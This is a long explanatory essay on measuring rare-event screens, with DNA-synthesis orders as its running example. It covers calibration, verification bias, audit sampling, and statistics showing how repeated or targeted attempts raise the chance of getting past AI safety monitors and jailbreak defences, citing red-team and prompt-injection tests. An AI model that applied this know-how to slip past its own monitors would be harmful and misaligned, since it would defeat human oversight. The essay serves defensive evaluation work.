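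Average precision is also hard to compare between test sets. Altman trained a detector on German recordings and tested it on Chinese ones. Its ROC area fell only from 0.994 to 0.963, but its average precision fell from 0.693 to 0.445. The disorder was half as common in the Chinese set, so precision would have fallen even if the detector had ranked the cases equally well. The method of calculation can also change the result. Davis and Goadrich give a case where joining distant points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines raises the area under it from 0.031 to 0.50.

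The belief that precision-recall areas are always better for rare cases has spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it, 167 of them without a source. The rest most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the curve for showing performance, not its area for choosing models. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still calls the precision-recall area more informative for highly imbalanced data, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says much the same of the curve. Jaspers and colleagues accept that neither area is best in general.

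### Measuring at a threshold people can use

A tester can avoid averaging over useless thresholds by fixing one limit and reporting performance there. The limit may be a false positive rate, a level of recall, or the number of alarms a team can review in a day. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend precision or recall among the top *K* cases when staff can act on only *K*. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of bank customers who move their money elsewhere, reports precision in the riskiest 1% of customers for this reason.

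Jaspers and colleagues built the RARE25 challenge around such a limit. Eleven teams submitted software to find early abnormal growths in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The public training set had 3,095 images, 158 of them with growths. The hidden test set had 26,408 images, 12% of them with growths, which is far more than doctors see in routine checks. The organizers therefore also scored every system on 1,000 random resamples that kept all the healthy images but only one abnormal image per 100 healthy ones. They ranked the teams by precision at the threshold where a system found 90% of the growths.

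| Winning system | Full test set (12% abnormal) | Resampled (about 1% abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 90% recall | 32.0% | 3.5% |

Both columns show the same system, and only the mixture of images changed. No team's precision reached 4% at the realistic base rate. The winner had an ROC area of 0.920 on the full set, but its precision there implies it flagged about 27% of healthy images to find 90% of the growths. One team had reported 97.25% accuracy on images it had held back from training, along with a precision of 8.9% at 90% recall.

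The base rate also changed which team had the largest area under the precision-recall curve. The challenge winner led on the full set with 0.822, but another team led on the resampled sets with a median of 0.532. A supplier that compares screens by this measure should therefore test them at roughly the base rate it expects.

Altman pooled 66,951 recordings and kept the natural base rate of about 471 harmless recordings for each true case. On the final test set, the chosen system had an ROC area of 0.950 and an average precision of 0.595. At its preset threshold, it found 8 of 14 true cases and raised 3 false alarms among 6,699 other recordings, for a recall of 57% and a precision of 73%. Its accuracy was 99.87%, compared with 99.79% for a system that never raises an alarm. The figures that depend on the 14 true cases are rough, as Altman's wide confidence intervals show.

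A fixed limit doesn't show what would happen at other limits. A doctor who knows the precision at 90% recall can't tell whether accepting 85% recall would remove most of the false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues also object to demands such as "at least 90% sensitivity". Hospitals may need very different thresholds to meet the same demand, and it doesn't account for the number of healthy patients who must have further tests.

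A fixed number of alarms keeps the workload steady, but the team then reviews 100 orders a day whether none are dangerous or 200 are. A fixed score threshold lets the workload vary. In Altman's study, the same type of detector was trained separately on German and Chinese recordings, and the score that marked off the top 1% was 2.7 times as high in the German set as in the Chinese one. A supplier that copies another company's threshold could therefore get far more or far fewer alarms than it planned for.

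### Calibration

A calibrated system's scores are true probabilities, so about 1% of the orders it gives a 1% chance of danger are dangerous. Neither area reveals poor calibration, because both depend only on the ranking of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave the areas unchanged, but doctors relying on the new numbers would advise even patients at extremely high risk against more extensive surgery.

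Good calibration doesn't show that a system can find dangerous orders. In the running example, a system that gave every order a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish a toxin gene from any other. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a system separates dangerous orders from harmless ones. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (one for dangerous, zero for harmless), so a perfect score is zero. However, with ten dangerous orders in a million, a system that rates every order as certainly harmless scores 0.00001, which looks almost perfect.

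Calibration often fails when engineers train a system on data with a much higher share of dangerous cases than occurs in use. Suppose half the training examples are dangerous and the system gives an order a 50% chance of danger. In a stream with one dangerous order per 100,000, the same evidence implies a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Engineers can correct the odds if they know the real base rate. Only two of the eleven RARE25 teams explicitly recalibrated their scores after training. One was the winner, which adjusted for the expected ratio of 100 to 1.

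### When is an alarm worth raising?

A calibrated probability can be compared directly with the costs of the two errors. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Here *p* is the probability that an order is dangerous, *C*_false is the cost of a false alarm, *C*_miss is the cost of a miss, and correct decisions cost nothing.

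- If the system raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false.
- If it lets the order pass, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss.

An alarm is cheaper when *p* × *C*_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

raise an alarm when *p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a review costs $100 and missing a harmful order does $10 million of harm, an order is worth reviewing when the chance that it is harmful exceeds 100 / 10,000,100, or about 1 in 100,000.

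When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is the special case of expected cost in which both errors are weighted equally. They used an AI model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

Expected cost reverses the ranking that accuracy gave in the million-order example. The silent system misses ten dangerous orders, at a cost of $100 million. The system with 99% recall causes about $1 million of unnecessary reviews and, on average, $1 million of harm from missed orders. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a related measure called net benefit, where *n* is the number of cases and *t* the threshold:

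net benefit = TP / *n* − (FP / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

With *t* at 1 in 100,000, the system achieves 98% of the net benefit of a perfect one.

The rule applies to each order separately. Even if 0.1% of a system's alarms are real, thousands of them may not be worth reviewing, because a few very suspicious orders could account for most of the true alarms. The derivation also assumes that reviewers stop every dangerous order they see, whereas Bulgakov and Turchin's cost formula allows for interventions that sometimes fail. If reviewers stopped only half of the dangerous orders, each alarm would prevent half as much harm, and the threshold would double to about 2 in 100,000.

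### When nobody can price the harm

The rule's weak point is that nobody knows *C*_miss, the expected harm from missing a pathogen order, because most such orders might lead to nothing and one might start a pandemic. If the expected harm is $100,000, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000. If it is $10 billion, the threshold is 1 in 100 million, and the supplier might have to review almost every order. Someone who wants a particular threshold can probably find a defensible estimate of harm to support it.

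Even for a well-studied disease, experts disagree about how to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary operations. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps doctors choose between more and less extensive surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed risk thresholds for the more extensive surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor accepts 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, and at 40% only 1.5.

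A supplier that fixes a review budget instead still puts a price on a miss. Suppose its team has time for 100 orders, and the next one on the list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. By letting that order pass to save $100, the supplier acts as if a miss costs less than about $100,000. A budget is practical because it needs only a ranking, not calibrated probabilities, and because a team can't hire reviewers overnight. But managers who never calculate the price it puts on a miss can't judge whether that price is too low.

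Nikolopoulos suggests setting an explicit tolerance for false alarms, based on past practice, capacity or estimated losses, and keeping it fixed as events become rarer. This amounts to assuming that a miss becomes worse in proportion to how rare the event is. He argues that the assumption suits financial regulators, for whom one default among very safe loans is alarming. It suits gene synthesis less well, because a pathogen does no more damage when fewer people try to order it.

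Flores and colleagues propose averaging a system's performance over a plausible range of costs. Bulgakov and Turchin note that the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm is easier to estimate than either amount, and sometimes a rough bound on it is enough. If each false alarm costs $100, reviewing System A's top 100 orders costs about $9,400 and misses four dangerous ones, while reviewing System B's top 10,010 costs $1 million and misses none. System B is therefore cheaper if a miss costs more than about $250,000. A supplier that is sure a miss would cost more than that can choose System B without knowing whether the harm would be $10 million or $10 billion. This threshold depends on the base rate. If there were one dangerous order in the million instead of ten, it would be about $2.5 million.

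## How can anyone know how many dangerous cases were missed?

When we compared Systems A and B, we assumed we knew which ten orders were dangerous. A real supplier knows only about the dangerous orders it has caught, but recall also depends on the ones it missed. Precision is easier to measure because staff investigate the alarms anyway and can count how many were real. To measure recall, someone has to search for dangerous orders among the nearly one million that passed, or test the system on dangerous orders from another source.

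### When staff check only the alarms

Doctors usually reserve the definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose screening test was positive, so they rarely discover the cancers that screening missed. If they calculate recall from only the patients who had both tests, the result is too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this bias in 54% of them.

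Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers the biopsies found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. If, within each group, cancer is as common in the other patients as in those who had biopsies, there are about 117 cancers in all. The scan would have caught about 67 of them, a recall of 57%.

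A DNA supplier checks a far smaller share of the orders that pass, which makes the bias worse. Suppose its staff investigate every alarm and a random share *u* of the passed orders. With *r* for the true recall, the recall they should expect to see is roughly

apparent recall = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *u*)

If reviewers check 1% of the orders the screen passed and count only the misses they find, a true recall of 60% looks like 99.3%, and a true recall of 20% looks like 96.2%. If they check none, any recall above zero looks like 100%.

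The supplier can correct for this by scaling up the misses it finds, as Cronin and Vickers did, but the result is unreliable when it finds only a few. In the cancer example, finding two missed cancers instead of five would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%, finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers identified a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% after finding no missed cases among 435 women. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The recall of 65% in a heart disease study was much more stable because it was based on 32 missed cases, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed it by only three percentage points.

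Social media companies publish a figure with a similar flaw. The "proactive rate" in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* is the share of the rule-breaking content Meta acted on that it found before users reported it. If Meta acts on 1,000 posts, 950 of which it found itself, the rate is 95% whether it missed 50 other posts or 50,000. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* describes internal documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on only about 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook disputed this and pointed to its estimates of how often users see such content.

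### OpenAI's 98.7%

AI companies can avoid verification bias by testing a monitor on conversations they already know to be dangerous. OpenAI (2025) described such a test in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety report on two new models. Red-teamers, who try to make a model do harm, spent about 1,000 hours on biological risks and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated how its monitor, a model that can block another model's answers, would have handled them. The monitor missed four, so its recall was 305 / 309, or 98.7%.

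The miss rate in this test was 1.3%, but four misses are too few to measure it precisely. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.3%. If the true miss rate were above 3.3%, a test of this size would produce four or fewer misses less than 2.5% of the time. At the lower limit, four or more misses would be just as unlikely. A company planning for 1,000 dangerous conversations might therefore expect to miss as few as four or as many as 33.

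Even this interval is valid only if the 309 conversations are independent and typical of the dangerous conversations the monitor will meet. Red-teamers often try variations on an idea that worked, and similar conversations provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The 309 also include only conversations that the red-teamers recognised as unsafe.

OpenAI did not report how many harmless conversations the monitor would have blocked. A monitor that blocked everything would have had a recall of 100%. No one can calculate precision from the 98.7% either, since that also requires the base rate.

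The test also gave each conversation only one chance to get through. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not simulated attackers who try new strategies after being blocked, and said it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them.

A different set of test conversations could produce a very different figure. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the LessWrong forum, OpenAI reported 84% for the monitor on its later ChatGPT Agent. The test set was different and the monitor may have been too, so the two figures don't show whether OpenAI's monitoring got worse.

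### The rule of three

Even if OpenAI's monitor had caught all 309 conversations, its true miss rate could still have been about 1%. With a miss rate of *m*, the probability of catching *n* independent positives in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials. The result is an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower.

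The last column below shows how long red-teamers would need to produce that many positives at the pace of OpenAI's campaign.

| Positives tested, with none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Red-teaming time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 32 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 97 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 970 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9,700 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 97,000 hours |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3 / *n* is too high for such a small test. Even if a supplier knew about all ten dangerous orders in its million and had caught every one, it couldn't rule out a miss rate of one in four. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 positives with no misses, or about five years of full-time work for one red-teamer. With one miss, it takes about 4,700 positives.

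### Can a threshold go below one miss in N?

A supplier with only 100 known dangerous orders might want a miss rate far below 1%. Setting its threshold just under the lowest score among the 100 would catch all of them, but the next dangerous order from the same population would have a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) point out in *Extreme Binary Classification* that existing methods that make no assumption about the distribution of scores can't guarantee a miss rate below about 1 / *N*, where *N* is the number of known dangerous cases.

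Their own method makes such an assumption. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. In the DNA example, the supplier would take roughly the √*N* lowest-scoring dangerous orders and calculate how far, on average, they fall below the next one up. If dangerous orders thin out exponentially towards the bottom of the scale, the threshold should go below the lowest known score by

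margin = average distance × −ln(1 − *Q*)

Here *Q* is a confidence level, which Gruffaz and colleagues suggest setting at about 0.95 for 100 positives. That makes the margin about three times the average distance. If the ten lowest-scoring orders average two points below the eleventh, the supplier sets its threshold six points below the lowest order and accepts the extra false alarms.

Gruffaz and colleagues compared the method with others on four data sets, including credit card fraud and cancer screening. They scored each method by the number of harmless cases it cleared per missed positive, and theirs did well, especially on records of corruption and on a small cancer trial. But the fraud data contained only 492 positives. Even if the method had missed none of them, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to 0.6%, three times the 1 / *N* it was meant to beat. So the method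 offers a reasoned way to choose a cautious threshold, but a test on the same few positives can't confirm that the threshold achieves its aim.

Gruffaz and colleagues admit that their assumptions are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to check in practice. The method requires dangerous cases to become rare quickly as scores fall, which is doubtful when people disguise their orders. It also requires accurate labels, because one very ordinary order mislabelled as dangerous will lower the threshold enough to flag a large part of the stream.

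### Auditing the orders that passed

The most direct way to find misses is to investigate a random sample of passed orders. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why this fails when positives are very rare. To estimate recall with a standard error of *w*, an auditor needs to label about

recall × (1 − recall) / (*w*² × *b*)

randomly chosen cases, where *b* is the base rate. For a recall of 90% and a standard error of three percentage points, that means 100 dangerous orders, and an auditor would have to examine ten million orders to find them at one in 100,000. The formula for accuracy is the same except that it leaves out *b*, so an auditor can estimate an accuracy of 90% equally well from 100 orders. This may be one reason why accuracy figures are so common.

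A smaller audit can give false comfort. Suppose the supplier's system has caught nine dangerous orders and missed one, and the supplier investigates 10,000 of the 990,000 passed orders. The audit has a 1% chance of including the missed order, so it will almost certainly find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of passed orders, or about 300, could then still be dangerous. With nine caught and up to 300 missed, recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%. To show that no more than one passed order in a million is dangerous, the supplier would have to audit about three million, three times as many as it received.

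Meta has the same difficulty when it samples views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that reviewers often find too few examples of the rarest violations to support an estimate, so the company gives only an upper limit. It uses the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda. Even if reviewers found no examples, they would need to check about 7,500 views to set a limit that low.

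### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Auditors can do better by sampling more heavily from the passed cases that are most likely to be misses. Meta does this for some violations by sampling more views from the parts of its services where they are more common. A DNA supplier could use the screen's scores, since an order that only just passed is more suspicious than one that scored near zero. To keep the estimate unbiased, the auditor weights each miss by one divided by its chance of selection.

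Suppose a system has missed four dangerous orders. Three are among the 10,000 passed orders closest to the threshold, and the fourth is among the other 980,000.

| Audit of 10,000 passed orders | Audited near the threshold | Audited elsewhere | Misses found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 100 | about 9,900 | 0.04 |
| Half near the threshold | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 |

In the second audit, each miss found near the threshold counts as two because the auditor examined half of those orders, while each miss found elsewhere counts as 196.

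Measured gains have been large, although the tests used data with far more errors to find. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested several designs on a private data set of 342,035 cases, 0.44% of which the model had labelled wrongly. With 500 labels, dividing the cases into groups cut the average squared error of the estimate by a factor of 2.6 compared with random sampling. Choosing cases by score cut it by a factor of 4.2, and combining the two cut it by a factor of 6.3. Marchant and Rubinstein also updated the sampling weights after each batch of labels, and tested this on pairs of product records, where about one pair in 1,000 described the same item. With 5,000 labels, their estimates of the precision-recall curve stayed close to the true curve, while those from random samples varied so much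 that they were "essentially useless".

These methods work only if the scores are a reasonable guide to where the errors are. On a small breast cancer data set, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random. The problem is more serious when someone is trying to fool the screen, because a successful disguise gives a dangerous order a low score. Even if the second audit above found no dangerous orders among the 5,000 it checked far from the threshold, there could still be almost 600 in that group. The supplier would know much more about its near misses but very little about the orders that fooled the screen completely.

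### Making or planting positives

Because real positives are scarce, testers often make synthetic ones. A program can produce thousands by altering known examples, enough to measure a very low miss rate for cases of that kind. But 3,000 variants of 30 known orders may behave more like 30 tests than 3,000, and the rule of three then puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 10% instead of 0.1%. Gruffaz and colleagues add that common methods of generating extra positives blend the known ones, so they never produce a case outside the known range. High recall on synthetic cases therefore shows that the system recognises the kinds of case its developers already knew about.

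Red-teamers can think of cases that aren't in any data set. If any of these get through, the developer learns of a real weakness, whatever percentage of attempts the screen caught. That percentage is harder to interpret, because recall in a red-team test could be lower or higher than in use. It could be lower because most people who misuse a model probably put in less effort than a professional tester, or higher because a determined group has more than 1,000 hours to spend.

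A planted case is a known positive that a tester puts into the live stream without telling the staff. For a DNA supplier, it might be a test order that management can stop before anything ships. Synthetic and red-team cases usually test only the software, but a planted order also goes through the customer check and the sign-off, so it can reveal a miss caused by an overworked reviewer. Each planted case takes staff time, so a supplier will probably plant dozens rather than thousands. If it plants 30 and catches them all, it has good evidence that the process works in general, but a miss rate of 10% is still possible.

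Occasionally, the police or another supplier discover dangerous orders without the screen's help. The share of these orders that the screen had also flagged estimates its recall. If it had flagged 15 out of 20, the estimate would be 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. This estimate would probably be too high, since people careless enough for the police to catch may also be easier for a screen to catch.

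### When experts disagree about what was dangerous

All of these methods need someone to decide whether a case was dangerous, and that person can be wrong. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* notes that researchers assume the definitive test is nearly perfect, though it is often only the best one available. Even small errors matter when real misses are rare. If a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless order in 1,000 as dangerous, an audit of 10,000 passed orders will produce about ten imaginary misses and probably no real ones. Extrapolating to all 990,000 passed orders gives about 990 misses, so a system that caught nine of ten dangerous orders will seem to have a recall of about 1%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss. The opposite error is harder to correct, because nobody looks again at a dangerous order that an auditor has called harmless.

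A change in labelling can also be mistaken for a change in the amount of harmful content. According to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta reported that its estimates for nudity, violent content and bullying on Facebook had risen in one quarter, largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would begin to use AI in measuring how much rule-breaking content users see. This could make much larger samples affordable, but if the AI that labels the sample makes the same mistakes as the AI that screens the content, the audit will miss the same cases.

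Experts sometimes disagree, as the industry working group did over some DNA sequences. Suppose a test set contains 100 sequences that every expert calls dangerous and 20 on which the experts are evenly split. A screen flags 98 of the first group and 8 of the second.

| Treatment of the 20 disputed sequences | Recall |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98 / 100 = 98% |
| Count each as half a positive | 102 / 110 = 93% |
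| Count them all as positives | 106 / 120 = 88% |

Testers usually leave disputed cases out or settle them by a vote. Meta, for instance, may have two people review a sample and bring in a third if they disagree. A vote produces a definite label, but the published figure doesn't show how close the decision was. Marchant and Rubinstein's method also accepts probabilities as labels, as in the middle row of the table.

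A probability makes sense if the experts are unsure about a fact, such as whether a poorly studied gene produces a toxin. Further research might settle the question, and 93% is then a fair estimate of the recall it would show. A probability makes less sense if the experts agree about what the gene does but disagree about whether a supplier should treat it as dangerous. No experiment can settle that, so recall has no single true value until somebody chooses a definition. AI companies face the same choice over ambiguous biology questions. A tester can at least publish the recall under each definition, along with the number of disputed cases. A regulator who would count all 20 disputed sequences as dangerous can then see that the screen missed 14 of 120, rather than two of 100.

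## What does a test score mean once people try to get past the screen?

Even if experts agreed on every label and testers had thousands of positives, the recall they measured would apply only to cases like those in the test. Using a test score to predict future performance ordinarily means assuming that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. That assumption fails here because people can change what they order once they learn something about the screen, so the dangerous orders a supplier receives depend partly on the screen.

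### Average case and worst case

Suppose a tester tries 100 kinds of dangerous request equally often. The screen always catches 90 of the kinds and misses 13% of attempts at each of the other ten. Its average miss rate is 1.3%, the same as OpenAI's monitor in the red-team test. Its worst-case miss rate is 13%, and that is the chance of getting past the screen on each attempt for anyone who knows one of those ten kinds and uses it.

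A worst-case miss rate is informative only if there is a limit on how much effort people can spend trying to get past the screen. With unlimited time, somebody could probably find a dangerous request that passes almost any screen, so the rate would be close to 100% for nearly all screens. Testers therefore set a budget of attempts, hours or money and measure how often people succeed within it.

The test may also leave out the cases the screen handles worst. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while AI models in use answer billions a day. It found that the risk of the most dangerous queries grows in a regular way with the number of queries. A tester with 1,000 queries can therefore measure how risk rises from the top 1% to the top 0.1% and extrapolate to the worst query in 100,000. This estimate accounts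 for more queries of the same sort, but not for people who study the screen before writing their queries.

### What repetition does

If each attempt passes with probability *q*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. So

chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

The table applies this to OpenAI's 1.3% and to the two ends of its confidence interval.

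| Attempts | Miss rate 0.4% | Miss rate 1.3% | Miss rate 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 12% | 29% |
| 50 | 18% | 48% | 81% |
| 100 | 33% | 73% | 97% |

To keep the chance of at least one miss in 50 attempts down to 1%, a screen needs a miss rate of about 0.02%. To show this, a tester would need about 15,000 positives with no misses, by the rule of three.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a similar example, in which a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, although no single attempt is more effective. They add that repetition can multiply the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as dangerous, a test with 90 attempts per target could report success on about 60% of targets even if nothing dangerous got through.

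Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from being blocked. Their later attempts may have a better chance than the first, and the formula then gives too low a figure. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extracting training data from AI models, proves that the formula still gives an upper limit if *q* is the highest chance that any single attempt could have. In the example with 100 kinds of request, the highest chance is 13%, so the limit for ten attempts is 75%, compared with 12% when *q* is the average. Nobody knows the highest chance for a real screen.

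The formula overestimates the chance of getting through when the company bans people. Suppose each blocked attempt has a one-in-five chance of getting the account closed for good. With a 1.3% miss rate, a person then has about a 6% chance of ever getting through, however many attempts they planned. Bans are this effective only if they apply at every supplier. If the person can start again at each of ten suppliers that don't share information about rejected customers, the chance rises to 47%. Bans also don't stop 50 strangers from trying once each, and there is a 48% chance that at least one of them gets through.

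### When some targets are easier than others

How much repetition helps also depends on whether a person wants one particular thing or would settle for anything dangerous. These are the chances of success within 50 attempts in the example with 100 kinds of request:

| What the person does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Picks one kind at random and keeps trying it | 10% |
| Picks a new kind at random each time | 48% |
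| Knows a weak kind and keeps trying it | 99.9% |

The average miss rate is 1.3% in all three rows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also gives separate formulas for repeated attempts at one target and attempts at new targets.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why repeated attempts on a single random target help less than the average rate suggests. It uses data on repeated attempts to make AI models comply with 159 harmful prompts. Success on each prompt rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts, but the average over all prompts usually rose much more slowly, because a few prompts almost never worked. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such resistant prompts. It complied with every prompt within the attempts allowed, and its average rose faster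 than those of the other models.

A tester who publishes only the average therefore leaves out the information readers need to choose between 10% and 99.9%. Publishing the miss rate for the kinds of cases the screen misses most often would help more, although a tester might hesitate to name them.

### OpenAI's figures for 15 attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one set of results, on prompt injection, by number of attempts. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The test measures how well the agent resists these instructions, not how well a screen detects dangerous users, so it gives no recall figure for such a screen.

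The test used 1,810 curated attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses. OpenAI estimated the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over the behaviours the attackers wanted. Within 15 attempts, that chance was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, and a company could report Astra's 8.5% as "99.4% of attacks resisted".

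In a separate internal test, OpenAI counted each query on its own, and resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures fell by a factor of 18 in that test but only by a factor of three in the 15-attempt test. The two tests used different attacks, so the way of counting can't explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who saw only the per-query figures would probably expect a bigger improvement against a persistent attacker than the 15-attempt test showed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

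OpenAI also tested the model's refusals against attackers who adjust to its answers. Each attacker had *n* attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI calls the result the "worst-case defender success rate", though it covers only the attackers OpenAI used.

### Screening as a game

The repetition formula treats the screen and the attempts as fixed, while game theory models how each side would respond to the other. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game between a spam filter and a spammer, who can alter spam but not legitimate mail. Every alteration has a cost, and the spammer makes the least costly one that gets a message through, as long as the message is worth more than that. The filter's designer then works out which messages the spammer would have altered and adjusts the filter. The model assumes that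 each side knows the other's costs and methods, and that the spammer doesn't expect the adjustment.

They simulated the game on 2,412 legitimate e-mails and 481 spam messages. The last two columns follow from their counts.

| | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 | 80% | 96.7% |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 | 0% | 83.3% |
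| Adjusted filter, altered spam | 93 | 0 | 81% | 96.8% |

The ordinary filter missed every altered message and was still 83% accurate. The number of false alarms didn't change, so an operator who watched only false alarms wouldn't have noticed the misses.

The adjusted filter's recovery is encouraging, but it relied on knowing what the spammer could do and at what cost. When Dalvi and colleagues changed which alterations the spammer could make, misses rose to 408, and the adjustment reduced them only to 164. When they let both sides keep adapting, the adjusted filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but performance swung between two levels without settling. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied opponents who must first learn about the filter.

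*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar game in which the applicants need not be criminals. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a player called Contestant may pay to look better before Jury applies it. Jury knows what each change costs. The solution is roughly to raise the passing score by the number of points people would pay to gain. If the true standard is 50 points and anyone would pay for up to ten more, Jury sets the passing score at 60, which only people who started with about 50 or more can reach.

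They prove that an efficient algorithm can bring Jury arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs are "separable", which roughly means that each position has its own cost, wherever a person starts. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. On 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, their method beat a standard classifier under even a small amount of simulated gaming, including when their cost estimates were partly wrong.

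This guarantee has limited value for rare dangers because it concerns accuracy, and a rule that accepts everyone is already almost perfectly accurate. Dalvi and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting misses and false alarms separately.

Raising the threshold also burdens honest people. In the example, someone with 55 points met the true standard but now has to get five more. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in the institution's accuracy increases this burden. At a DNA supplier, small laboratories might have to produce more documents. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) objects that most work in this field assumes the designer knows exactly how people will respond. A DNA supplier may catch only a few dangerous orders, so it has little evidence of how people will respond.

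### When alarms fall

A supplier that improves its screen and then sees fewer true alarms may conclude that the screen is scaring people off. But they may have gone to another supplier, or learned to get through. Suppose that last year 100 dangerous orders arrived, of which the screen flagged 90 and missed ten. This year it flags 45. Here are three possible explanations, assuming that the other supplier catches only 40% of dangerous orders:

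| | Dangerous orders received | Flagged | Missed | Missed by the other supplier | Total shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: half give up | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Displacement: half go elsewhere | 50 | 45 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Evasion: more get through | 100 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The supplier's own records show 45 true alarms in every row, while the number of dangerous orders shipped has halved, more than tripled or risen more than fivefold, depending on the row. Figures from other suppliers could reveal displacement. Planted orders could show whether the screen still catches what it used to, but they would reveal a new form of evasion only if the tester had also thought of it.

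Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, model how a screen changes behaviour. In the simplest version, people obey a rule if doing so costs them less than

reward for passing × (recall − false positive rate)

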